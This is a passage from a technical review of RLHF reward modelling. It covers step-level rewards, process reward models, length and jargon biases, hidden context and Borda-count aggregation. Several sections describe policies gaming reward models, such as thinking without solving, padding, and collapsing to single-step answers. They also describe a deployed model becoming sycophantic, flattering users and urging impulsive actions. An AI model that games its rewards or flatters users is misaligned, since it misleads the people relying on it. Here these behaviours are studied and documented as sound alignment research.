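The researchers compared this with ordinary RLHF and with a version that spreads the score evenly over the tokens. The average reward during training was:

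| Task | Attention weights | Ordinary RLHF | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 8.32 | 7.21 | 6.60 |
| Summaries | 9.18 | 9.03 | 9.03 |
| Dialogue | 6.55 | 5.78 | 6.44 |

Spreading the reward evenly across tokens gives no information about which tokens mattered, yet on dialogue it produced about 86% of the improvement. Most of the benefit there seems to have come from getting some reward earlier. On film reviews the even spread did worse than ordinary RLHF, so the attention weights must have contributed something. In AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated evaluation, the attention method's dialogue responses beat those of ordinary RLHF 69.3% of the time.

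Length mattered too. When the researchers forced the film reviews to run to 140–160 tokens, ordinary RLHF often became unstable and the methods with a reward at every token did not. (They had not searched widely for settings that might have rescued ordinary RLHF.)

Attention weights are never negative, so every token gets a reward with the same sign as the final score. If the answer with the false sentence had scored +1 because the rest was excellent, the false sentence would have received +0.6, the largest share. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Attention can indicate which tokens the reward model weighted heavily, but not whether those tokens raised or lowered the score.

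### Asking people to mark the errors

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, ran two experiments on rewards for parts of a response. The first varied only where in the text the policy received its reward. A GPT-2 policy wrote continuations of up to 48 tokens for web prompts known to provoke toxic text, and an existing toxicity detector called Perspective supplied the reward. In one condition, the detector scored the finished text. In the other, it scored the text after every sentence, and the reward for each sentence was how much it lowered the toxicity score, with a rise giving a negative reward.

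Those sentence rewards add up to the single reward, apart from a constant. Toxicity, measured as the worst of four samples for each prompt, was 0.192 before training. It fell to 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards, and the sentence-reward policy also wrote more fluently. This is good evidence that the placement of a reward can matter by itself, though the texts were very short. Sentence rewards required extra calls to the detector, one for each sentence.

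For the second experiment, the researchers collected new labels from workers, who read answers to ambiguous factual questions and marked spans that were irrelevant, repetitive, incoherent, false or unverifiable. The workers also noted missing information. Two workers seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error. The researchers therefore trained one reward model to judge facts sentence by sentence, another to judge the relevance of shorter stretches between commas or semicolons, and a third to score the completeness of the whole answer. The first two models gave the last token of each segment +1 if the segment was clean and −1 if it was faulty.

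Marking errors and comparing answers each took workers roughly six minutes per question. Comparing took that long because workers had to read four long answers and judge all six pairs.

The resulting policy made fewer factual errors than one trained on overall preferences. In 200 comparisons of completeness, people preferred its answers 39 times and the other policy's 19 times, with ties in the rest. The result for overall quality was closer, at 61 to 49, and the gap is small enough to be chance. Each kind of error also had its own reward model, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from locating errors and how much from separating them by type.

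Wu and colleagues' preference model was also weak, picking the answer people preferred only 57.2% of the time. The completeness model was right 70.9% of the time on its own, narrower comparisons. Part of their method's advantage over ordinary RLHF may reflect how hard it is to judge several long answers as wholes.

### Labelling each step of a solution

Mathematical reasoning suits feedback on parts of a response because a solution divides into steps, and each step is usually right or wrong. An outcome reward model learns from whether the final answer was correct. The usual training method, as Lambert describes it, copies that label onto every token, so the model learns to estimate at each point how likely the solution is to reach a correct answer. A process reward model learns from a separate label for each step.

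*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared outcome and process reward models at OpenAI. People labelled each step of a model's solution as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get more from each label, the researchers mostly showed people solutions that had a wrong final answer but that their best process reward model at the time rated highly.

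The process reward model's score for a solution is the probability that every step is correct, computed as the product of the step probabilities. Nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.10 give about 0.09, so a single bad step gives the whole solution a low score. Using this score to choose among many sampled solutions solved 78.2% of 500 held-out problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 samples each, the process reward model picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

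Those two reward models had been trained on different data, so the researchers ran a smaller, controlled comparison. They used their large process reward model to label the same sets of solutions for two small models, one trained on labels for each step and the other on a single label for each whole solution. The model trained on step labels did better at every dataset size. A third model, trained on whether the final answer matched the correct one, did worst. Checking only the final answer marks a solution as correct even if its reasoning is faulty.

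Lightman and colleagues tested how well a reward model can choose among finished solutions. They did not train the policy, so they did not test how well the reward model assigns credit during training. Uesato and colleagues had earlier found that step and outcome labels led to similar final performance on grade-school mathematics. When DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model in 2025, its researchers counted process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts.

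Work on step labels has since spread beyond mathematics. *BioPRM* (2026) presents a verifier for biological laboratory protocols that judges every step, names the type of error and judges the whole protocol separately. The actions that agents take in software are harder to label. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, so developers have to estimate this from how the attempt turned out.

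### Getting step scores from outcome labels

People may not need to label steps if outcomes can reveal which steps were good. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a verifier only on whether final answers are correct. The verifier's score for a partial solution then estimates the chance of success, as the value function did in the five-sentence example. A large enough drop in this score from one step to the next marks the first error. *AutoPSV* then uses these automatic labels to train a step-level verifier.

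*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead has the verifier write out its reasoning before it predicts whether a solution is correct, and rewards it only for that prediction. Checking the steps properly makes a correct prediction more likely, so the verifier also gets better at judging steps. According to the paper, this should happen when the validity of the steps determines the outcome and the verifier can't predict the outcome without reasoning. Tone and clarity in an essay don't obviously meet those conditions.

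Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, offer the most general argument that outcome labels can be enough. Their method looks for step rewards whose sums match the totals in the data. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected total reward of a policy $\pi$, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the estimate that uses the learned step rewards $\hat r$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor,

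$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of labelled responses, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of reward functions under consideration, and $C$ a measure of how far the policy strays from the data. The result needs these conditions:

- The outcome label is the sum of the true step rewards. For comparisons, judges must follow the Bradley-Terry model applied to those sums.
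- The true reward function is one of those under consideration.
- The state contains everything that affects what happens next.
- The data cover what the policy will do. $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes some action in some state and how often the policy that produced the data did so, and it must not be too large.

Under these conditions, learning from outcomes needs more data than learning from step labels only by a factor that is polynomial in $H$. That can still be a lot. For a fixed error, the bound on the number of labelled responses grows with $H^3$, so ten times as many steps could require a thousand times as many responses. (It is an upper bound, and the real cost may be lower.)

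The coverage condition is a serious problem for text. Different sequences of chess moves can lead to the same position, so a learner can use data from one game to learn about others. In a language model the state is the entire text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to it. Jia and colleagues make this point when they discuss direct preference optimisation. With tokens as actions, covering the individual steps means covering whole responses. If training makes each of 200 tokens just 10% more likely, the whole response becomes about 190 million times more likely, and $C$ is at least that large. The theorem is more useful for robots, where many paths can lead to the same state.

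The guarantee also doesn't ensure correct credit assignment, because it bounds only the error in a policy's total reward. The learned rewards for two steps can be wrong in opposite directions and cancel out in that total.

Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as a step reward without changing which policy is best, whereas using predicted values directly can change it. In the five-sentence example, the prediction was 0.5 after the second sentence. If training rewarded every sentence with the current prediction, the policy could add another 0.5 to its total reward with each harmless filler sentence it inserted before the error. Rewarding the change in the prediction avoids this, because filler leaves the prediction unchanged.

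### How policies exploit step rewards

Cheng and colleagues found a similar problem with a process reward model trained on PRM800K. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of its own reward and all later rewards. In one of their training examples, the policy spent three steps thinking about the problem and six solving it, and got the answer wrong. Before any baseline or KL penalty, the sums were 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 for the thinking steps and negative for every solving step. Updating on these sums makes thinking more likely and solving less likely. Policies trained this way learned to think about a problem and never solve it, and training with summed rewards collapsed almost at once.

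Their remedy credits a response with its lowest step reward instead of the sum:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\min(r_1, \dots, r_n)\big].$$

Steps up to and including the worst one share its reward, and steps after it get nothing. In practice the researchers use a smooth version of this rule, which gives lower rewards more weight. On the same example, it made all nine steps less likely, with the largest reduction at the first incorrect one. Best-of-n sampling with process reward models often scores a solution by its lowest step reward, so the change also makes training match how people use these models to choose between solutions.

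When the minimum replaced the sum, training on step rewards performed as well as training on checked final answers in about 30% as many training steps, so the sum was a large part of the problem. The best policy also used checked answers for a tenth of the reward signal, and averaged 53.3% across five mathematics benchmarks.

The minimum has its own weakness, because an extra step can lower it but never raise it. Cheng and colleagues also found policies whose solutions shrank to one step or none, and they changed their baseline calculation partly to prevent single-step solutions. Answer checking sometimes failed too, because the checker accepted some long, highly repetitive responses as correct. Training on those responses caused a collapse within five updates.

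Adding up rewards across segments does not always make answers much longer. Wu and colleagues gave a reward of +1 for every error-free segment, which in principle encourages writing more of them, but answers to their development questions grew only about 5% longer than before reinforcement learning.

Changing how the rewards combine cannot correct a reward model that misjudges the steps. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy trained directly on a process reward model can exploit systematic errors in its scores without reasoning any better, and considers such models unsafe as the main source of reward. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing process reward models usually fail to generalise to problems harder than those in the standard benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than language models prompted to criticise each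 step.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* argues that a process reward model brings back two problems that checking final answers had removed, since its score for each step is opaque and can be gamed. It replaces the learned judge with program checks derived from the input and output types each operation declares. These checks need no step labels, but they do need declared types, which the sentences of an ordinary answer don't have.

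## Which qualities earned the score

A comparison records which response won but not why. The winner may have been more accurate, longer, politer or better laid out than the loser, and often several of these at once. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so training can lower the loss by giving higher scores to responses with any feature that tends to accompany winning.

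Suppose that in every training pair the winner is one unit more accurate than the loser and also 200 words longer. Here are two possible reward functions:

$$r_1 = 2 \times \text{accuracy}, \qquad r_2 = \text{accuracy} + 0.5 \times \frac{\text{extra words}}{100}.$$

Both score the winner 2 points higher in every pair, which implies an 88% chance of winning and a loss of about 0.13. The data therefore give no reason to prefer one over the other, and testing them on more pairs of the same kind would not provide one.

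The difference matters once a policy is trained to maximise the score. Under $r_2$, 200 words of padding raise the score as much as one unit of accuracy, so an answer that is one unit less accurate but 400 words longer scores higher. Adding words is usually easier for a policy than getting more facts right.

Some weight on length may be justified, since longer answers are often more complete. But $r_2$ gives just as much reward for words that add nothing.

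### Length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama policies with PPO on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions, Stack uses upvotes on technical questions, and RLCD contains synthetic preferences between dialogue responses. Average response length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

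To find out how much of the reward gain came from length, the researchers sorted responses into 20-token bins and compared scores before and after training within each bin. Gains within bins made up 53% of the total on Stack, 27% on RLCD and only 2% on WebGPT. (The WebGPT figure is shaky because few responses after training were as short as those before it. A run with a stronger KL penalty gave 15%.)

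They then replaced the reward model with a formula that only rewarded responses for being close to a target length. Language models imitating human annotators compared each policy with the model before reinforcement learning. The table gives win rates, with average length in tokens in brackets:

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
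| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length formula, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of 8 samples, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The learned reward model did no better than a formula that ignores content. A preference for long answers among the evaluators doesn't fully explain this, because picking the longest of eight samples gave longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD but lower win rates. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty prevented repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach the target length by writing more descriptively.

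The labels in the training data favoured longer responses only slightly. Always choosing the longer response would match the label 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. Yet among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. The reward models learned little from most comparisons, and their strong predictions, right or wrong, usually favoured the longer response. Because length is easy to learn, a slight preference for it in the labels can become a strong preference in the scores.

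Newer reward models can have the opposite problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them near the top of a standard leaderboard. Each school mathematics problem had a correct answer of about 171 words, a wrong one of about 184 and a padded correct one of about 477. A reward model that tracks correctness should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. An older model built on DeBERTa preferred the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several of the newer models preferred it less often, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

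### Jargon, vagueness and hedging

Correlations in ordinary data can't isolate the effect of one feature, because a response with more jargon may differ in other ways. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore had a language model rewrite responses to add one feature at a time. The model then rewrote each result to remove the feature, so that both versions had been rewritten. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority judgement was used.

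Four reward models disagreed with the majority of people on more than half the pairs testing jargon and more than half of those testing vagueness, but on only about 15% of those testing lists, which people also liked. Across the five features tested, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's. The training data favoured jargon only slightly, as it did length. When just one response in a training pair contained jargon, that response won 54.4% of the time.

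Reward models also tend to give lower scores to answers that express uncertainty. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, the accuracy of the five reward models fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored wrong answers higher when they were stated without hedging. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text can also affect a score. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call such traits "survivor features" because they hypothesise that these traits are what remains when a complex judgement is reduced to one number.

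### Agreement with the user

Agreeing with a user is right when the user is right, so it accompanies good answers as well as bad ones. Excessive agreement or flattery is called sycophancy. To test reward models for it, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions on which a model already scored the correct answer highest. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message and counted how often the model's scores favoured the suggestion:

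| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

Ideally the first column would be 0% and the second 100%. The Rufus-Air recipe uses the last model in the table as its reward. Even in the best result, a wrong suggestion changed the outcome on nearly a quarter of the questions that the model had got right.

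Some of DeBERTa's failures with wrong suggestions probably come from instability when the prompt changes, rather than from deference. Before the suggestion was added, it scored the correct answer highest on all these questions. A correct suggestion should not have changed that, but the rate fell to 60.2%.

The result for sycophancy was milder. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that on opinionated questions such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", people chose the more sycophantic response about half the time, and reward models chose it slightly less often. Reward models may therefore partly reflect what people choose.

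OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, like comparisons between responses, don't record the rater's reasons.

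OpenAI believes that the changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, suppose flattery lowers a response's score on the primary signal by 0.5 points and raises its score on the thumbs signal by 0.8. If the two signals have equal weight, flattery raises the combined score by 0.3, despite the primary signal's penalty.

OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI did not report how much each one, including the new signal, contributed to the sycophancy.

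Testing before the launch missed the problem. OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, none of its launch tests measured sycophancy, and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI's trials with users rely partly on thumbs ratings, so behaviour that a thumbs-based reward had encouraged would tend to score well in them. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it and later called that the wrong decision.

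### Goblins and gremlins

A reward can also favour a quality that nobody would think to test for. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

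OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. That figure measures how consistent the preference was across datasets, but not how large it was.

The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for that personality, yet use of "goblin" and "gremlin" increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI also found many examples containing the words in its supervised fine-tuning data, where model-written text had probably reinforced the habit. It retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4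 despite never having a Nerdy setting.

OpenAI does not describe how this reward produced its scores, so the case isn't evidence about Bradley-Terry models in particular. It shows that an opaque reward can keep favouring an unintended feature until someone searches the outputs for it.

### One output per attribute

Asking labellers to rate each quality separately is one way to find out what earned a score. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) argues that ordinary preference data doesn't specify what makes a response helpful, so models can learn to favour length instead. Its dataset has 37,000 samples rated for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, as well as overall helpfulness. Its successor, *HelpSteer2* (2024), describes every point on its scales. For correctness, a 4 means completely accurate with no necessary details missing, and a 3 means mostly accurate with a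 small amount missing. Labellers can also record their confidence in the correctness rating.

A reward model can then have one output per attribute. ArmoRM, presented in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), works as follows:

1. It starts from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that has already been trained as a Bradley-Terry reward model, and leaves that network unchanged.
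2. A new linear layer learns by regression to predict a rating for each attribute. ArmoRM has 19 of these outputs, including honesty, verbosity and safety.
3. A second component, called a gate, reads the prompt and sets a weight for each output.
4. The weighted sum is the reward.

Writing $h(x,y)$ for the hidden state, $w_k$ for the weights of output $k$ and $g_k(x)$ for the gate's weight on it, the reward is

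$$R(x,y) = \sum_k g_k(x)\, w_k^\top h(x,y) = \Big(\sum_k g_k(x)\, w_k\Big)^{\!\top} h(x,y).$$

The right-hand side has the same form as an ordinary scalar reward model, except that its last layer changes with the prompt. The policy still receives one number and can offset a low rating on one attribute with a high rating on another. But developers can see the separate ratings and change how they are combined.

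Suppose response A gets 4 for correctness and 1 for verbosity, response B gets 3 and 4, and the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. B wins by 3.3 to 3.1. The breakdown shows that B's extra verbosity earned 0.9 points, more than the 0.7 it lost on correctness. Developers can set the verbosity weight to zero without collecting new labels, and A then wins by 2.8 to 2.1. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) uses this flexibility to train policies on preferences built from different mixtures of ArmoRM's outputs.

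The weights don't show whether each output measures the attribute it is named after. If labellers tended to give long answers higher marks for correctness, the correctness output will reward length even when the weight on verbosity is zero. ArmoRM's outputs are also all computed from the hidden states of a network trained on plain comparisons, so any shortcut that network learned can affect every output. Even an attribute with a weight of 0.8 hardly affects the ranking if every response gets nearly the same rating for it. ArmoRM's gate also sets different weights for different prompts, so there is no single set to check.

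Named outputs don't make the rest of the network easier to follow either. *reward-lens* (2026) traced how the score gap between two responses builds up through the layers. In an ordinary Skywork reward model, the gap reached half its final size about 90% of the way through, whichever quality was tested. In ArmoRM, which has named outputs, the gap reached that point earlier on average, but the timing varied much more from pair to pair.

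Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to separate qualities without attribute labels. They represent a response as a list of non-negative factors, push most of them towards zero, and add up the rest with non-negative weights. This is meant to stop many small cues from together determining the score. The output is still one number, and because the model learns only from comparisons, someone has to work out afterwards what each factor means. Written rubrics usually end in a weighted sum too, as Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Rubric System*, but the verdict on each criterion can still be inspected.

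### Correcting the data instead

Defenders of the scalar reward model can reply that the comparisons are at fault. Suppose the example at the start of this section also included an equal number of pairs in which the more accurate response wins despite being 200 words shorter. In these new pairs, $r_1$ would still put the winner 2 points ahead, but $r_2$ would score the two responses equally, and its loss would be 0.69, compared with 0.13 on the original pairs. Training would then favour $r_1$, which also gives each response a single score.

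Singhal and colleagues balanced real preference data by length. They grouped pairs of responses by their difference in length, then discarded some pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often in each group.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Length correlation before | Length correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 70% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
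| RLCD | 80% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The Stack results are the best evidence for the reply. The policy trained on the balanced reward model averaged 148 tokens, down from 203 before reinforcement learning, and beat the ordinary PPO policy 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation but left the reward model barely better than chance. On RLCD, it hardly changed the correlation, and the resulting policy beat ordinary PPO only 44% of the time.

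The falls in accuracy may make balancing look worse than it is. Discarding pairs leaves less training data. And if the preferred answers in the test pairs also tend to be longer, a reward model that ignores length loses accuracy on those pairs even if its scores reflect quality better.

Another change to the data avoided this loss. The researchers added pairs in which a rejected response to the right prompt is ranked above a preferred response to a different prompt. This cut the correlation with length to between 0.35 and 0.43 on the three datasets, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. But the policies still wrote longer responses than before reinforcement learning.

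Developers can also combine methods. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) balances the sample by length and adds a separate length term to the reward during training, so that the rest of the model can learn to score quality.

To discourage particular features, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither response had a given feature, added it to the losing response, and kept the original winner. After the reward models were trained further on these pairs, their average rate of disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their results on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. The rate fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose for lists, from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for sycophancy, from 40.6% to 44.4%. The original models had not favoured these two features more often than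 people did, so the new pairs biased them too far against both.

These results support the reply for features that are easy to measure and that labellers don't really want. Sycophancy is harder to remove. Fein and colleagues tried removing the direction in the reward model's hidden state that corresponds to agreement. A similar method had worked for length, but here it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects such as less agreement with correct ones. Better data would have to include many examples of users who are confident but wrong, judged by people who know the right answer.

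### Whether a correction has worked

Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy against a Skywork reward model, with four runs at each of three length penalties. Under the strongest penalty, which subtracted 8 points per 100 tokens, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. The policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy where they had started, so the penalty caused both changes.

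The researchers attribute the lost accuracy to the length penalty discouraging hedging, which reward models already score lower. Having less room to work out an answer may also account for some of the loss. They changed the reward rather than the comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show that balanced data would have the same effect.

Testing only the targeted feature isn't enough. Lamparth and colleagues also re-evaluated a published method that adjusts rewards for length. Across all prompts, it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But a policy chooses among responses to the same prompt, and in that comparison all four of the newer reward models tended to score shorter responses higher after the correction. For three of them, the correlation was stronger than before.

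The same paper proves a more general limit. It constructs four cases with the same reward model, correction and fixed test set, but different reference policies. The trained policy depends on the reference policy, but the test-set scores don't, so they are identical in all four cases. In one case the correction works, in another it helps but shifts a second bias, in a third it shifts a second bias without helping, and in the last it makes the policy worse. Even someone who knew the true quality of every test response could not tell which case applied.

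Developers can get around this limit by training or sampling with the corrected reward, then measuring both quality and other features in the policy's responses. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough of this evidence to confirm that its method had removed a bias cleanly. Twelve reported better policies but did not track whether other unwanted features had changed.

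Even a thorough check covers only the features that someone has thought to measure. Developers can balance a dataset for response length because they suspect that length affects the score, but OpenAI had no reason to balance one for mentions of goblins until its models started producing them.

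## Whose preference it was, and how strong

Suppose a chatbot can give answer A or B to a question, and 80% of judges prefer B by 1 unit of utility, while the other 20% prefer A by 10. If every judge picks the answer they like better, B wins 80% of comparisons. A Bradley-Terry reward model then scores B higher than A by $\log(0.8/0.2) = \log 4$, or about 1.39. But A has the higher average utility. If the answer each judge likes less counts as 0, A averages 2 units ($0.2 \times 10$) and B averages 0.8 ($0.8 \times 1$).

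Very different groups of judges can produce the same 1.39:

| Judges | B's share of choices | Learned lead for B | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% prefer B by 1, 20% prefer A by 10 | 80% | 1.39 | A ahead by 1.2 |
| 80% prefer B by 10, 20% prefer A by 1 | 80% | 1.39 | B ahead by 7.8 |
| All prefer B by 1, but pick wrongly 20% of the time | 80% | 1.39 | B ahead by 1 |

The first two groups disagree in the same proportions and differ only in how strongly they feel. The third group doesn't disagree at all. Asking each judge the same question several times would identify the third group, because its members would change their answers, but it would not separate the first two.

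Disagreement and strength of preference both matter even when there are only two responses. Cyclic preference, where majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, requires at least three responses.

The averages in the table assume that one judge's unit is worth the same as another's, which the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not establish. Someone who rejects that assumption can still object that the reward model gives a response the same score whether the majority prefers it mildly or strongly.

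### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judge's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the judge's identity, the day of the week, the instructions the judge was following, and a lapse of attention.

Their example is an assistant that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Trained on everyone's comparisons, the assistant mentions the grant less often. This makes its answers slightly better for most users and much worse for the students who need the money.

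### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda count

The Borda count is a voting rule that, applied to reward models, scores a response by the average probability that a judge prefers it to another response to the same prompt. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry fitting ranks responses by their Borda count, whatever the hidden context.

The proof needs only the slope of the loss. Write $P(a \succ b)$ for the share of choices that $a$ wins against $b$. Changing the score $r(a)$ changes the loss at a rate proportional to

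$$\sum_{b} \big[\, \sigma(r(a) - r(b)) - P(a \succ b)\, \big].$$

At the minimum this sum is zero, so the model's predicted win rate for $a$, averaged over all opponents, equals the actual average. (The sum can include $a$ itself, with its predicted and actual win rates both set to one half.) The predicted average rises with $r(a)$, so one response scores higher than another exactly when its Borda count is higher. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments.

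The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Developers pick the pairs uniformly at random. If they draw some responses more often than others, the average gives those opponents more weight.
- There are unlimited comparisons.
- Each response can receive any score, independently of the others.

The last assumption fails for real reward models, because the same parameters produce every score. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Ge and others about reward models that apply a linear layer to fixed features. For some sets of responses and judges, such a model ranks response A above response B even though every judge prefers B. A true Borda count never does this, so sharing parameters can make the ranking worse. The result shows that this can happen, but not how often.

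Developers can also change the rule by cleaning their data. If they replace the judges' individual choices on each pair with the majority's choice, the fitted model instead ranks responses by how many pairs they win, which is called the Copeland rule. In the example, B would then appear to beat A every time, and the data would no longer show that 20% prefer A.

### What the Borda count does with strong feelings

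For a single judge, a response's Borda count depends only on the fraction of other responses it beats. So with two responses, a judge who prefers A by 10 units has the same influence as one who prefers B by 1 unit. With many responses, a strong preference can count for more if the judge ranks other responses between the two, but extreme utilities still tend to count for less than they would in an average of utilities.

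That disadvantages the students who need the Pell Grant. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whichever group has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar trade-off with the Borda count, which favours responses that most people find acceptable but, according to critics, rewards bland answers over distinctive ones.

The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility when hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every response, as carelessness might. The example doesn't meet this condition, because utilities for A vary far more between judges than utilities for B. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average-utility ranking from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The first two rows of the table above show why, since the comparisons are identical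 but the better answer is different.

### The incentive to misreport

Because B's score depends on how B does against every response, judges can lower it by lying about comparisons that don't involve A. Suppose the policy also writes four poor answers, and everyone honestly ranks them below both A and B. The Borda counts are

$$A: \frac{0.2 + 4 \times 1}{5} = 0.84, \qquad B: \frac{0.8 + 4 \times 1}{5} = 0.96.$$

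Now suppose the 20% who prefer A claim that all four poor answers are better than B. B's count falls to $(0.8 + 4 \times 0.8)/5 = 0.80$, and A wins even though nobody has changed their vote between A and B. The majority could retaliate by claiming that the poor answers are better than A.

To gain by manipulating their labels, a judge would have to know roughly what the other responses were and how other people were voting. Paid labellers may have no reason to bother, but users who care about how a chatbot treats their politics or product might. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points to the Median-of-MLEs, a defence by Kleine Buening and colleagues that limits what judges can gain from such manipulation.

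The same arithmetic causes trouble even when everyone reports their preferences honestly. Suppose the minority really prefers the poor answers to B. With one poor answer in the pool, A's count is 0.6 and B's is 0.8, so B wins. With four poor answers, A wins by 0.84 to 0.80. If the four are paraphrases of a single answer, the result depends on how many paraphrases the policy happened to produce. Halpern and colleagues report a remedy by Procaccia and others that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, but developers first have to decide how to measure similarity.

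### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that output a distribution of utilities for each response instead of a single value. The spread represents disagreement caused by hidden context. This spread would remain even with unlimited data, unlike uncertainty from having too few comparisons.

One version outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response, and predicts that a judge will prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability

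$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

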